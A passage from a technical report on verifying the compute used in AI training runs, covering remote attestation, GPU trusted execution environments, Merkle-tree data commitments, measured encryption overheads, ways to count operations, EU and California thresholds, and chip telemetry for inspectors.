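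The researchers built a prototype by modifying Java's networking code and tried it on a file-sharing protocol modelled on Gnutella. Their checker tested whether a computer announced its own address and whether a file it offered existed. Five thousand message exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. They also adapted GIMPS, a volunteer project that searches for very large prime numbers, so that its server could test a volunteer's machine for speed and arithmetic accuracy before assigning it work. This showed what the machine could do, but not whether it then did the work.

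The idea of attesting a trusted observer applies to AI training, but the method does not. Haldar and colleagues say their analysis needs portable code, because native code (instructions compiled for a particular processor) has lost too much of the program's structure. AI chips train models with native code because it is faster. The low overhead is also weak evidence that checking AI training would be fast, since the checker inspected occasional network messages, whereas an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second.

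In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, also from 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble worried about market power. If a film distributor could see every customer's exact software, it could refuse to serve anyone using Linux. They wanted a machine to prove that it had some required property, such as keeping processes strictly apart, without revealing its configuration. A third party that both sides trust would evaluate a configuration S and sign a certificate that S has property P. The machine's security chip would check that its measurements match S, and then attest only to P. In another version, the machine would give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its configuration has a valid certificate without revealing the configuration.

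In *Property-based Remote Attestation*, a commentary on the two proposals, Bechtold (2005) said that both aim to attest without exposing the detailed configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble's proposal differs, he said, in translating the required properties into concrete configurations and back. This would suit a prover with secrets, since one trusted laboratory could examine its training code and a foreign verifier would learn only that the code had passed.

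But somebody must first establish the property, which Sadeghi and Stüble concede is difficult, if not impossible, for real systems. The security chip also attests only the state in which the machine started, so clusters A and B, which started in the same state, would receive the same certificate. A certificate about a cluster's configuration cannot show whether it has used fewer than 10^25 operations, because that depends on what the cluster has done since it started.

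Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, went after the running program itself. Their concern was an attack that takes over a program without changing its file, by steering it through fragments of its own code in an order the programmer never intended. The file's hash stays the same and attestation passes. C-FLAT therefore measures the path that the program takes. Each time the program jumps from one block of code to another, a protected measuring component updates a running hash:

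H_i = H(H_previous, N_i)

N_i is the identifier of the block the program is leaving. This applies the extend rule from measured boot to steps in a running program.

Each extra pass through a loop would change the final hash, so the verifier would need a separate correct value for each possible number of passes. C-FLAT avoids this by hashing the loop body separately, starting from zero, and counting the passes. For example, a simplified training program might have the blocks "load the model" (11), "take a gradient step" (23) and "save the weights" (35), with the gradient step repeated in a loop. The toy hash function divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, so loading gives 11 and the loop body gives 23. After the loop, the chain resumes from 11, and joining 11 and 35 gives 1135, which leaves 68. Runs of 1,000 and 100,000 steps both produce 68, along with the pairs (23, 1,000) and (23, 100,000)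 respectively.

The researchers tested C-FLAT on the control program of a syringe pump, which has 13,000 instructions and 20 loops. The final hash was the same however much fluid the pump dispensed, and the amount showed up only in the loop counts. The longest path record took 1,527 bytes. The loop counts are the closest thing in this early literature to a count of training compute, because the size of a training run is the number of gradient steps multiplied by the operations in each step.

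C-FLAT would not reveal the data, though. A gradient step follows essentially the same path through the code whether the training text is poetry or malware, and Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that alter only data. Their prototype intercepts every branch taken by a single-threaded program on a small device, whereas a training cluster runs an enormous number of threads across thousands of chips. They also assume that nobody attacks the hardware physically, which is reasonable for a hospital worried about malware but not for AI training, where the party with a motive to cheat has the chips in its own building.

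Later work has moved closer to attesting behaviour across whole clusters. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for high-performance computing that attests whether an AI agent's actions stay within its authorised job and looks for patterns across agents sharing a cluster. AEGIS covers what the agents do on the system, not the arithmetic of a training run.

### In what sense the technology already exists

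In 2020, Brundage and colleagues described two common uses of remote attestation. One shows which version of a program a machine is running, and the other shows that "a computation took a certain amount of time". The H100 offers version checks. Timing tests for tampering, because the remote party knows how long the genuine program should take, and a different time suggests that somebody has altered it. Neither use was meant to measure a training run of several months.

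CNAS was more optimistic in January 2024, finding that much of the functionality needed for on-chip governance was already widely deployed on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. Its examples include the iPhone, which installs only authorised apps, and multiplayer games that use a Trusted Platform Module to stop cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, however, concludes that research and development is still needed before workload attestation on AI accelerators meets the standard governance would require. It also cites an earlier assessment that detailed workload verification was not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data.

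These positions are compatible. A chip with a secret key, signed firmware and an isolated place to run code has most of what it needs to make a believable statement to someone far away, and CNAS is right that such parts are common. But the H100's boot report lacks any code that works out the statement "this run used 10^24 operations" for the chip to sign. Even the iPhone example is about code identity, since Apple decides which apps may run but does not learn everything people will do with an app by approving it. CNAS itself acknowledges that current AI chips have only some of the components its design requires.

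### Two ways to get from code to computation

On any chip, a measurement is a hash that identifies a file. A verifier can use it to learn about the workload only if the chip runs code whose identity implies something about the computation. That code could be the training program itself or firmware that monitors whatever program the user runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions proposals of both kinds: attestation within a trusted execution environment, which it credits to the CNAS report, and the snapshots of model weights that Shavit suggested.

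One way to learn what the chips computed is to continue the chain of measurements past the firmware, to the training program, its settings and its data. For cluster A, the verifier would receive hashes of all three, plus a hash of the finished weights. If someone the verifier trusts has read the program and confirmed that it stops after a fixed number of steps, the verifier can work out the size of the run. Someone has to review the program again whenever the developer changes it. The evidence also covers only the sessions in which the operator chose to run the approved program, so cluster B's operator could train with a different program.

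The other way leaves the training program alone and attests firmware that records what the chip does, for example by logging weight snapshots. One review of the firmware then covers every program the chip runs. If the chip will not work without the recorder, the log includes undeclared work as well, and cluster B's operator would have to explain 116 days of entries. But the log only samples the chip's activity, and the verifier needs further information from the prover to interpret it. The recorder must also find the weights in the chip's memory, and different training programs store them in different places.

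Neither method lets one chip provide evidence about another. To conclude that no other chip took part, the verifier needs a trustworthy list of existing chips and their owners, which is why Shavit added supply-chain monitoring to his scheme. The table assumes that the hardware is secure and that the attested code works correctly.

| Claim | Boot report | Attested training program | Attested recorder |
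|---|---|---|---|
| The chip booted firmware version V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chip ran a particular training program | No | Yes | Only if the recorder also logs the program |
| The run used a particular dataset | No | Yes, if the program hashes its data | Only with the prover's training records, which the verifier must check against the log |
| The run used N operations | No | Yes, if the program counts its steps on every chip | Only if the recorder counts them, or with the prover's training records |
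| The run produced particular weights | No | Yes, if the program hashes its output | In part: the log shows some shards at some moments |
| These chips worked on the same run | No | Only if the attestation covers the links between chips | Only if their logs fit the same training records |
| This chip did no other training | No | No | In part: only while the recorder was running, and only if its samples would catch the work |
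| No other chip did any training | No | No | No |

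## Attesting the training program inside a trusted execution environment

Attesting the training program is most useful if the program also reports facts about its own run and runs where the machine's owner cannot tamper with it. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) already provide much of what this requires, although chipmakers built them to protect cloud customers from the cloud company. Under a rule on AI training, the company that owns the server may also have written the training program, and the verifier does not trust it in either role. The TEE still helps, because the owner cannot swap the program without changing the hash in the attestation report.

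### From boot to a signed claim

The chain starts with the CPU, which sends the GPU its instructions and data. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with a CPU feature that isolates a virtual machine, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that exists only for that machine, measures what the machine boots, and signs the measurements on request. The measured image can include the GPU driver, which NVIDIA's own attestation leaves out.

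Software inside the virtual machine then challenges the GPU and checks its report. The driver and the GPU also establish a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that protect traffic between them (44 on an H100). The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the CPU encrypts data and puts it in a shared staging area, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Someone who controls the rest of the server can see the staging area but not the plaintext.

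Gu and colleagues could not fully confirm that compiled training code and training data are protected on their way to the GPU, because both pass through CUDA, whose core software is closed source. They saw CUDA fetch the right keys and call encryption functions, but rated the protection of that path as unknown.

The next step is to measure the training program itself. ENCLAVEX (Schambach et al.) adds a module to the virtual machine's operating system that hashes the machine learning program and signs the result. A separate service, running in its own TEE, compares the hashes of the virtual machine, the GPU and the program with a written policy. It releases secrets such as decryption keys only if all the hashes match. A verifier could use the same arrangement to ensure that only an approved program can decrypt a particular dataset or set of weights.

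ENCLAVEX also disables memory dumps inside the virtual machine, because its designers worried about administrators who can log in there. A verifier has more reason to worry, since the administrator works for the prover and could try to alter the program after the module has hashed it. The approved image would therefore have to block all administrator access. Schambach and colleagues tested their system with an eight-billion-weight Llama model answering prompts on one H200. They measured no slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine, but they did not test training.

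The developer can hash each training data file and then hash the hashes together in pairs until one value is left. Suppose four files have the hashes 31, 62, 15 and 90 under the toy function used earlier, which divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Joining 31 and 62 gives 3162, which hashes to 58, and joining 15 and 90 gives 1590, which hashes to 38. Joining 58 and 38 gives 5838, which hashes to 18. The developer commits to those four files by sending the verifier 18 before training starts. If it later swaps the third file for one with the hash 16, the final value becomes 21.

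Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. It lets the developer reveal one file and keep the others secret. To prove that the third file belongs to the set, the developer hands over that file with the hashes 90 and 58, and the verifier recalculates 18. For a million files, the proof needs 20 hashes. The training program also has to check each file against the tree as it reads it, or the commitment would have no connection to the run.

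During training the program counts its steps and multiplies them by the operations in each step. At the end it hashes the finished weights. It then hashes the verifier's nonce, the settings, the data commitment, the operation count and the weight hash together. Intel's and AMD's attestation reports both have a 64-byte field that software inside the virtual machine can fill in, and the program puts this last hash there. The CPU's signature therefore covers the program's own results as well as the measurements of the machine. If every check passes, the verifier can believe a much more useful sentence than the one a boot report supports:

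*On genuine hardware, program P ran with settings S on the data committed to as D, and its output was an operation count N and final weights with the hash W.*

### Adding up a run that stops and restarts

Large runs stop and restart, sometimes because hardware fails, so one run may produce many of these reports. The operator of the prohibited cluster in the earlier example could use these restarts to pass off its run as the training of a hundred small models.

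To prevent this, the program should also report the hash of the weights it started from. If session 2 starts from the weights that session 1 produced, the two hashes match, and the verifier adds the counts. If two sessions start from the same weights, the history branches, and the verifier adds the counts along the branch that leads to the model in question.

The operator might instead start a session from weights that it trained on unmonitored chips. The starting hash would then match no earlier report, and the verifier should treat the earlier computation as unknown, not as zero. A strict rule could refuse the report. An acceptable run would start either from random weights that the program generated itself or from weights in a report the verifier already holds. Changing a few weights between sessions would not help the operator, because the hashes would no longer match.

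### Who reads the program

Suppose a developer writes a program that trains nothing and outputs "10^24 operations". The TEE will run it correctly, the CPU will sign the result, and every hash and signature will be valid. The verifier can detect the trick only if somebody has reviewed the program with that hash and noticed that it does no training.

The review has to cover more than the training script, because the script relies on several layers of other software. For example, the training tests in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) used NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel, which is built on the Transformers and PyTorch libraries. Those libraries in turn use NVIDIA's communication library, CUDA and the GPU driver. A change in any layer could change what the chips compute or what the program counts.

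The developer may also want to keep the training code secret. A trusted laboratory could certify the code in private, as in Sadeghi and Stüble's scheme. Alternatively, the developer could run the secret code under a small, public measuring program in the same TEE, and outsiders would review only the measuring program. This design works only if the secret code cannot interfere with the measuring program or feed it a false count, which is hard to guarantee when the two share GPUs.

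*Laminator* (2024) is a software framework that a developer could use to package such claims as "property cards", which are structured descriptions of a model or its training data. Developers already publish descriptions like these, but readers have to take their word for them. In Laminator, a TEE attests to the properties, and the framework combines the attestations with certificates in an "assertion bundle". The verifier checks the bundle using certificates from the TEE's manufacturer and obtains a set of verified cards. The proof of concept ran on Intel's SGX, which isolates a single process on a CPU. The design does not depend on SGX, but a CPU prototype is weak evidence that it would work for training on thousands of GPUs.

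Attestable Audits, a 2025 proposal by Schnabl and colleagues, does something similar for benchmark tests. The model and the test questions go into a TEE, so the developer can keep its weights secret and the auditor can keep the questions secret. The prototype ran benchmarks on Llama 3.1. If a report on such a test and a report on a training run contained the same weight hash, the verifier would know that the tested model was the one the run produced.

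### What was available in 2020

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues found secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) only on commodity hardware, such as ordinary CPUs, and not on AI chips. They therefore called for security features on AI chips, or at least for agreement on good practice for using existing enclaves.

A research system called Myelin is evidence that training in an enclave is possible. It trained ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network, in 12.9 minutes per pass over the data, about 5 per cent slower than the 12.3 minutes it took without protection. The protected model reached 90.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.4 per cent for the unprotected one. An enclave does not change the arithmetic, so the lost accuracy probably came from differential privacy, which Myelin also uses and which adds noise during training to hide individual examples.

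These figures were encouraging, but ResNet-32 has only about half a million weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a month after Brundage and colleagues published, has 175 billion. Nobody could train a model of that size on CPUs in a reasonable time, so the method was impractical for such models until accelerators had their own TEEs.

### How many GPUs one environment can cover

The H100 provided that TEE, but at first a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated in April 2026 that this limit remained, and concluded that TEEs suited small, single-GPU checks better than full training runs. For the limit, it cites an earlier proposal by Petrie and colleagues for tamper-proof chip enclosures rather than NVIDIA's documentation, which contradicts the claim.

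NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for the H100 and H200 puts eight GPUs and four switches into one confidential virtual machine. The switches connect the GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips. Attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, which Gu and colleagues attribute to concern about speed. They worked with one GPU because their eight-GPU server did not yet support several.

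Multi-GPU support came later for Blackwell than for Hopper. In release notes from August, NVIDIA (2025) listed Protected PCIe for eight Hopper GPUs but supported Blackwell chips only one at a time. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight-GPU B200 servers worked with version 590 of the driver. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. In another version of that page, NVIDIA adds the B300 and requires the operator to assign all the GPUs on a server to a single confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says these Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic, unlike Hopper servers.

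Rubin's rack-wide environment takes in 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says that the platform's chips are in full production.

| Generation | Most GPUs in one environment | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8, in one server | Plaintext |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | 8, in one server | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72, in one rack | Protected, according to NVIDIA |

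The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, because Verma and Drean ran training jobs on both kinds of eight-GPU server. For Rubin, the evidence consists of NVIDIA's own product descriptions. The plaintext links on Hopper matter more to a verifier than to a cloud customer, because a prover that owns the server can try to tap or alter the traffic on the board without time pressure.

### The cost in training speed

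Two measurements of the overhead of training inside GPU TEEs differ by a factor of more than thirty. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the higher overhead in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the data, and combines its gradients with those of the other GPUs at each step.

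The GPUs usually combine gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, it takes n − 1 rounds to add the pieces up and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. In each round, every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so one exchange costs each GPU 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations. The training software also splits the gradient into k portions and sends each one as soon as it is ready:

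cryptographic operations per training step = 4 × k × (n − 1)

Four GPUs need 60 operations per step for ResNet-50, an image network with 5 portions, and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 142 portions.

On four GPUs, Lee and colleagues found that training steps took 8.68 times as long as without protection on average across their six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, the figures rose to 16 and 81.8. When they raised the size of each data transfer from the default of 44 megabytes to about 430, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9, while encryption time per transfer rose to only 1.6 times its previous level. This cut total encryption time by 90 per cent, and GPT-2 XL on four GPUs then took 3.03 times as long as without protection.

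However, Lee and colleagues measured their own encryption programs rather than NVIDIA's product, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs. They ran these programs on the GPUs' general-purpose processors and checked them against a real H100, coming within 16 per cent for every model. But that test used a single GPU, so it could not validate their results for traffic between GPUs, which dominated their findings. They also trained GPT-2 XL on one example per GPU at a time, which leaves very little computation in each step compared with the time spent on encryption.

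In June 2026, Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, measured the throughput lost when training models inside Intel TDX virtual machines. They used one server with eight H200s and another with eight B300s. They compared full fine-tuning, which continues training all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows the losses they measured, converted to running time.

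| Source | Set-up | Training job | Time compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, larger portions | 3.03 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 1.22 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 times |
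| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 1.27 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 times |

Encryption hardware probably accounts for much of the difference. Hopper servers do not encrypt NVLink traffic, while Blackwell's links have hardware that encrypts it at close to full speed, according to a reply in the forum thread on Blackwell. Verma and Drean found that large transfers between GPUs kept 89 per cent of their normal bandwidth on Blackwell and 94 per cent on Hopper. Lee and colleagues' figures are better read as the overhead of encrypting the same traffic in software. That overhead may also help explain why NVIDIA left the traffic unencrypted on Hopper.

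The remaining slowdown comes mostly from fixed delays. Arithmetic inside the GPU takes no extra time, but on a B300 the CPU needs 26 microseconds to start a function on the GPU, compared with 7.4 without protection. A training step can involve thousands of these starts. Each exchange between GPUs also takes roughly 10 to 15 microseconds longer. That delay is about the same on Hopper, whose links are unencrypted, so Verma and Drean attribute it to NVIDIA's closed firmware rather than to encryption. LoRA slows down more than full fine-tuning because it does less arithmetic between delays.

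Another drawback of Blackwell's stronger protection is that the GPUs have to add up gradients themselves, because the NVLink switches are outside the trusted boundary and can't read the traffic. On Hopper the switches are inside the boundary and can do the additions for the GPUs.

Verma and Drean ran each configuration once with protection and once without, usually over 80 to 100 steps, so small differences between the rows mean little. Their company has a commercial interest in confidential computing, although they report lower performance than NVIDIA does. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance for running finished models, not for training them. If the 21 per cent loss of throughput on the B300s carried over to the prohibited 116-day run in the earlier example, the run would take about 147 days. The longer run would be expensive for a prover, but a much smaller obstacle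 than a fortyfold slowdown.

### From one server to a cluster

The figure may not hold for larger runs, because neither study trained a model on more than one server. A run on 10,000 GPUs needs 1,250 eight-GPU servers or 139 Rubin racks. Each server would have its own confidential virtual machine, report and copy of the program. Before exchanging gradients, each copy would have to check the others' attestations and set up encrypted connections to them. It would also have to include their identities in its report. Otherwise the operator could connect unmonitored machines that contribute gradients, and no copy of the program would count their computation.

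The existing design is also weakest at handling traffic between servers. Lee and colleagues expect this traffic to pass through the CPUs' TEEs, where encryption would become the main bottleneck. Verma and Drean's measurements of transfers from CPU to GPU on a B300 give a rough idea of the slowdown. The fastest kind of transfer drops from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11 with protection on. Lee and colleagues put the gradients of a GPT-2 model at up to 6 gigabytes. Moving 6 gigabytes once would take about 0.1 seconds without protection and between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds with it. Another kind of transfer, which is slower without protection, reaches 15 gigabytes a second with it, but would still take 0.4 seconds.

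Chipmakers are developing a remedy called Trusted I/O, which would let an attested GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system. Gu and colleagues report that Linux first supported the link encryption and device authentication only in version 6.19, in February 2026, and that both Hopper and Blackwell still sent everything through the staging area with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

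## Counting the operations in a training run

A program inside a TEE can count its own training steps, but its total depends on what it treats as one operation. Without such a program, an outsider has to estimate the total from the hardware. Brundage and colleagues described this problem in 2020 under the heading "high-precision compute measurement". AI researchers had no standard method for measuring and reporting compute, so developers had no common format for publishing figures that others could check. Developers also mixed number formats within a run, trained on several kinds of hardware, and started from pretrained models, which made their figures harder to compare.

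They asked one or more AI laboratories to account for the computation in a single project as completely as they could, and to report whether others could adopt the method. They did not call for such accounting to be compulsory, and warned that it would be costly and that nobody knew how to judge its success. They were somewhat optimistic because a growing share of computing takes place in the data centres of a few cloud companies, which could apply one method to a large part of AI development.

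### What counts as one operation

A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. Developers often use several formats in one run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak rates of NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The last column shows how long 10,000 of these chips would need for 10^26 operations at those rates.

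| Format | Peak operations per second on one A100 | Days for 10^26 operations on 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.95 × 10^13 | 5,935 |
| 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | 371 |
| 8-bit integer | 6.24 × 10^14 | 185 |

An inspector who knows only that 10,000 A100s ran at full speed for 185 days can't tell whether they performed 5 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 10^26 in 8-bit. The US executive order of 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid it by switching to integers. But the order counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although the A100 can do 8-bit operations 32 times as fast.

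The chip may also perform more operations than the training method requires. Kimpson and colleagues call the first quantity hardware operations and the second model FLOPs. A developer can estimate model FLOPs from the design of the network. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its guess. This is the forward pass. Working out the gradient is the backward pass, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put its cost at about twice that of the forward pass. That makes two operations forward and four backward:

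operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that Shavit used.

Developers short of memory commonly discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If all the results are recalculated, the chips perform eight operations per weight per token instead of six. A run of 8 × 10^25 model FLOPs then takes about 1.07 × 10^26 hardware operations, so whether it exceeds a threshold of 10^26 depends on which of the two is counted.

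The formula also assumes that the network uses every weight for every token, but some designs use only a fraction of them. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies for the EU, lists complex architectures as one of the difficulties in estimating compute. It also says that the standardised methods Brundage and colleagues had found missing are still needed.

If a company takes a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with 2 × 10^24, its own training is far below 10^26 operations, but the model's total is 1.01 × 10^26. A rule has to specify which figure counts. If the total counts, the company needs a reliable figure for training that somebody else carried out, perhaps years earlier.

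### An upper bound from chips and time

Even without access to the software, a verifier can calculate the most that a group of chips could have done:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak rate × time

At Shavit's rate of 10^15 operations a second per chip, the prohibited cluster in the earlier example needs 116 days to perform 10^26 operations on its 10,000 H100s. No real run keeps every chip at its peak, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. If the chips average 40 per cent of their peak, the run takes 289 days.

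By this bound, a site with 500 H100s would need more than six years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, so an inspector could rule it out unless it was working with other sites. The inspector would need to leave a margin for number formats, though. If 8-bit arithmetic doubles an H100's rate, as it does an A100's, the six years become three, and the 116 days on 10,000 chips become 58.

The bound is much less helpful near the threshold. In 200 days, 10,000 H100s could perform at most 1.73 × 10^26 operations. They would have exceeded 10^26 if they averaged more than 58 per cent of their peak, but would have performed only 6.9 × 10^25 at 40 per cent. The number of chips and the dates are the same in both cases, so the verifier needs evidence of the fraction of peak the chips averaged.

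If a cluster mixes chip models, the verifier adds up their rates. A cluster of 6,000 H100s and 4,000 A100s has a combined 16-bit peak of about 7.2 × 10^18 operations a second and would need 160 days at that rate to perform 10^26 operations, while 10,000 H100s would need 116. An inspector who counted 10,000 "AI chips" without recording the models, and assumed they were all H100s, would overestimate the cluster's rate by more than a third.

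### The thresholds in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the same threshold as the revoked US order, 10^26 operations. When a model is reused, the Act counts the compute for later fine-tuning and other changes together with that of the original run.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 116 days at full speed. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk.

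The provider estimates the number of operations itself, and the estimate is partly a forecast if the model is still in training. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and supply the estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines explains what providers should estimate and how. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes two methods. One tracks GPU usage, multiplying the number of chips by their operation rate, the time and the average level of use. The other calculates the operations from the model's architecture, with a formula like the one for GPT-3. The total must include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which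 is training text written by another model.

Both methods start from the provider's own records. California's law also leaves developers to work out whether they have crossed its threshold, and neither law requires a signed measurement from a chip. A regulator can still test whether an estimate is plausible. Suppose a company reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, after training on 10,000 H100s for 60 days. The chips could have performed 5.2 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the company's figure implies that they averaged 17 per cent of their peak. The company might have a good explanation, but the regulator could ask why the average was so low. This check also assumes that the company has been honest about the number of chips and the dates.

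A company's own estimate may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a government can check whether it is false by demanding invoices and logs and questioning employees. A foreign government checking a rival has much less access to such evidence, which is why the proposals for verifying treaties use measurements from the chip.

### What the counters on a chip record

GPUs already record how busy they are, because operators want to know whether expensive hardware is idle. NVIDIA's documentation for its data-centre monitoring software defines one reading, graphics engine activity, as the fraction of time that any portion of the graphics or compute engines was active. The reading is an average over an interval, one second by default and a tenth of a second at the shortest. Averages suit an inspector better than snapshots, because a burst of work between two readings still counts towards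 the average. But since activity in any portion counts, a chip with a small part of its circuits constantly busy would read 100 per cent, the same as a chip working at full capacity.

A more useful reading measures activity in the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes this reading as the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor core pipeline is active. If an A100's tensor cores are active for 60 per cent of a day, multiplying that time by the chip's peak rate gives an upper limit of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.2 × 10^19 in 8-bit. The reading narrows the estimate considerably, but by itself it doesn't show which number format was used or how much of the pipeline was filled in each active cycle.

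Rahman and Tajdari tested how much can be learned from simpler readings. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds, during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were AI training, 352 were inference (running trained models), and the rest were jobs such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier on the readings, and it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They argue that training can be detected because the backward pass uses extra energy, which a developer can spread out over time but can't avoid using.

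The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training, which could mean some 300 false alarms at any moment in a data centre with 10,000 chips answering users' questions. It also did worse on training that someone had disguised after studying how the classifier worked. It identifies training but does not count operations. If it were reliable, a verifier could leave the chip-days spent on other work out of the upper bound. Under the EU's rules, however, this would wrongly exclude the operations a model uses to write synthetic training text, which count towards the threshold even though they are inference.

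### Why the firmware would have to sign the count

All of these readings pass through software on the host computer. The prover controls that software and can make it return any number. The H100's boot report doesn't prevent this, because it covers the firmware and not the readings that the driver passes on later.

For the readings to be trustworthy, code inside the chip would have to collect and sign them. Rahman and Tajdari set out three conditions. The monitor has to read the counters through a path that the owner can't tamper with. A key rooted in the hardware has to sign the data sent to the verifier, with a nonce so that the owner can't replay harmless readings from an earlier week. The monitoring software also needs attestation, because the owner could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

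Today's remote attestation could meet the third condition, since it was designed to check the identity of code. But Kimpson and colleagues state that the code it would need to check, attested monitoring firmware, does not yet exist, and neither do the tamper-resistant read paths. They studied a power meter outside the chip as an alternative and found that it constrains hidden computation only weakly.

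The firmware would also need to keep a running total of operations. One reading per second for 116 days comes to ten million readings per chip, or a hundred billion for a cluster of 10,000 chips, and a record that detailed could reveal more about the prover's methods than the prover would accept. A single total would reveal less, but it has to survive restarts, or the owner could reset it by switching the chip off and on.

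### Which chips worked on the same run

Even with signed operation totals from every chip, an operator could still train one large model and claim to have trained many small ones.

Timestamps would not show whether a group of chips trained one model or several. If 10,000 chips each report 1.2 × 10^22 operations over the same months, they may have trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or two groups of 5,000 may have trained separate models with 6 × 10^25 each, both below the US threshold. To distinguish these cases, a verifier has to know which chips exchanged gradients. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore treats a cluster's configuration as something to verify in its own right. It notes that training the most advanced models requires very fast communication between chips, and suggests encrypting the links between them as one way to establish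 which chips are connected.

Even with a complete record of the links, the verifier would have to use some judgement. Two groups of chips might train separately for months and then merge their results, or one group might generate synthetic data for the other and send it as ordinary files. The EU would count the operations used to generate that data towards the total, but a record of gradient exchanges would not show them. Another approach is to use Shavit's weight snapshots to check whether the contents of different chips' memories fit a single training record.

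### Timing a chip from outside

An alternative to trusted counters is to test how busy a chip is by giving it a task. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that the owner may have modified both the host computer and the GPU. A challenger sends the chip a problem of known difficulty and times the answer, which comes back late if the chip is occupied with something else. The researchers built four such tests and ran them on two NVIDIA chips, the H100 and the older, much smaller T4.

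The first is a hash puzzle like those used in cryptocurrencies. The chip has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, which it can only do by trial and error. On a T4, the puzzles took longer when a small language model using about 2 gigabytes of memory was running alongside, and longer still alongside a model that used 9 gigabytes. Solving times also varied by chance. They followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a challenger would need about 100 puzzles to estimate the average time to within 10 per cent.

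Luck affects the second test much less. The chip squares a large number repeatedly. Each step needs the previous result, so the chip cannot speed up a chain by splitting it between cores. With 256 chains running in parallel on a T4, the times were far more consistent and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. But this test uses the chip's general-purpose cores, and most of AI's heavy arithmetic happens elsewhere.

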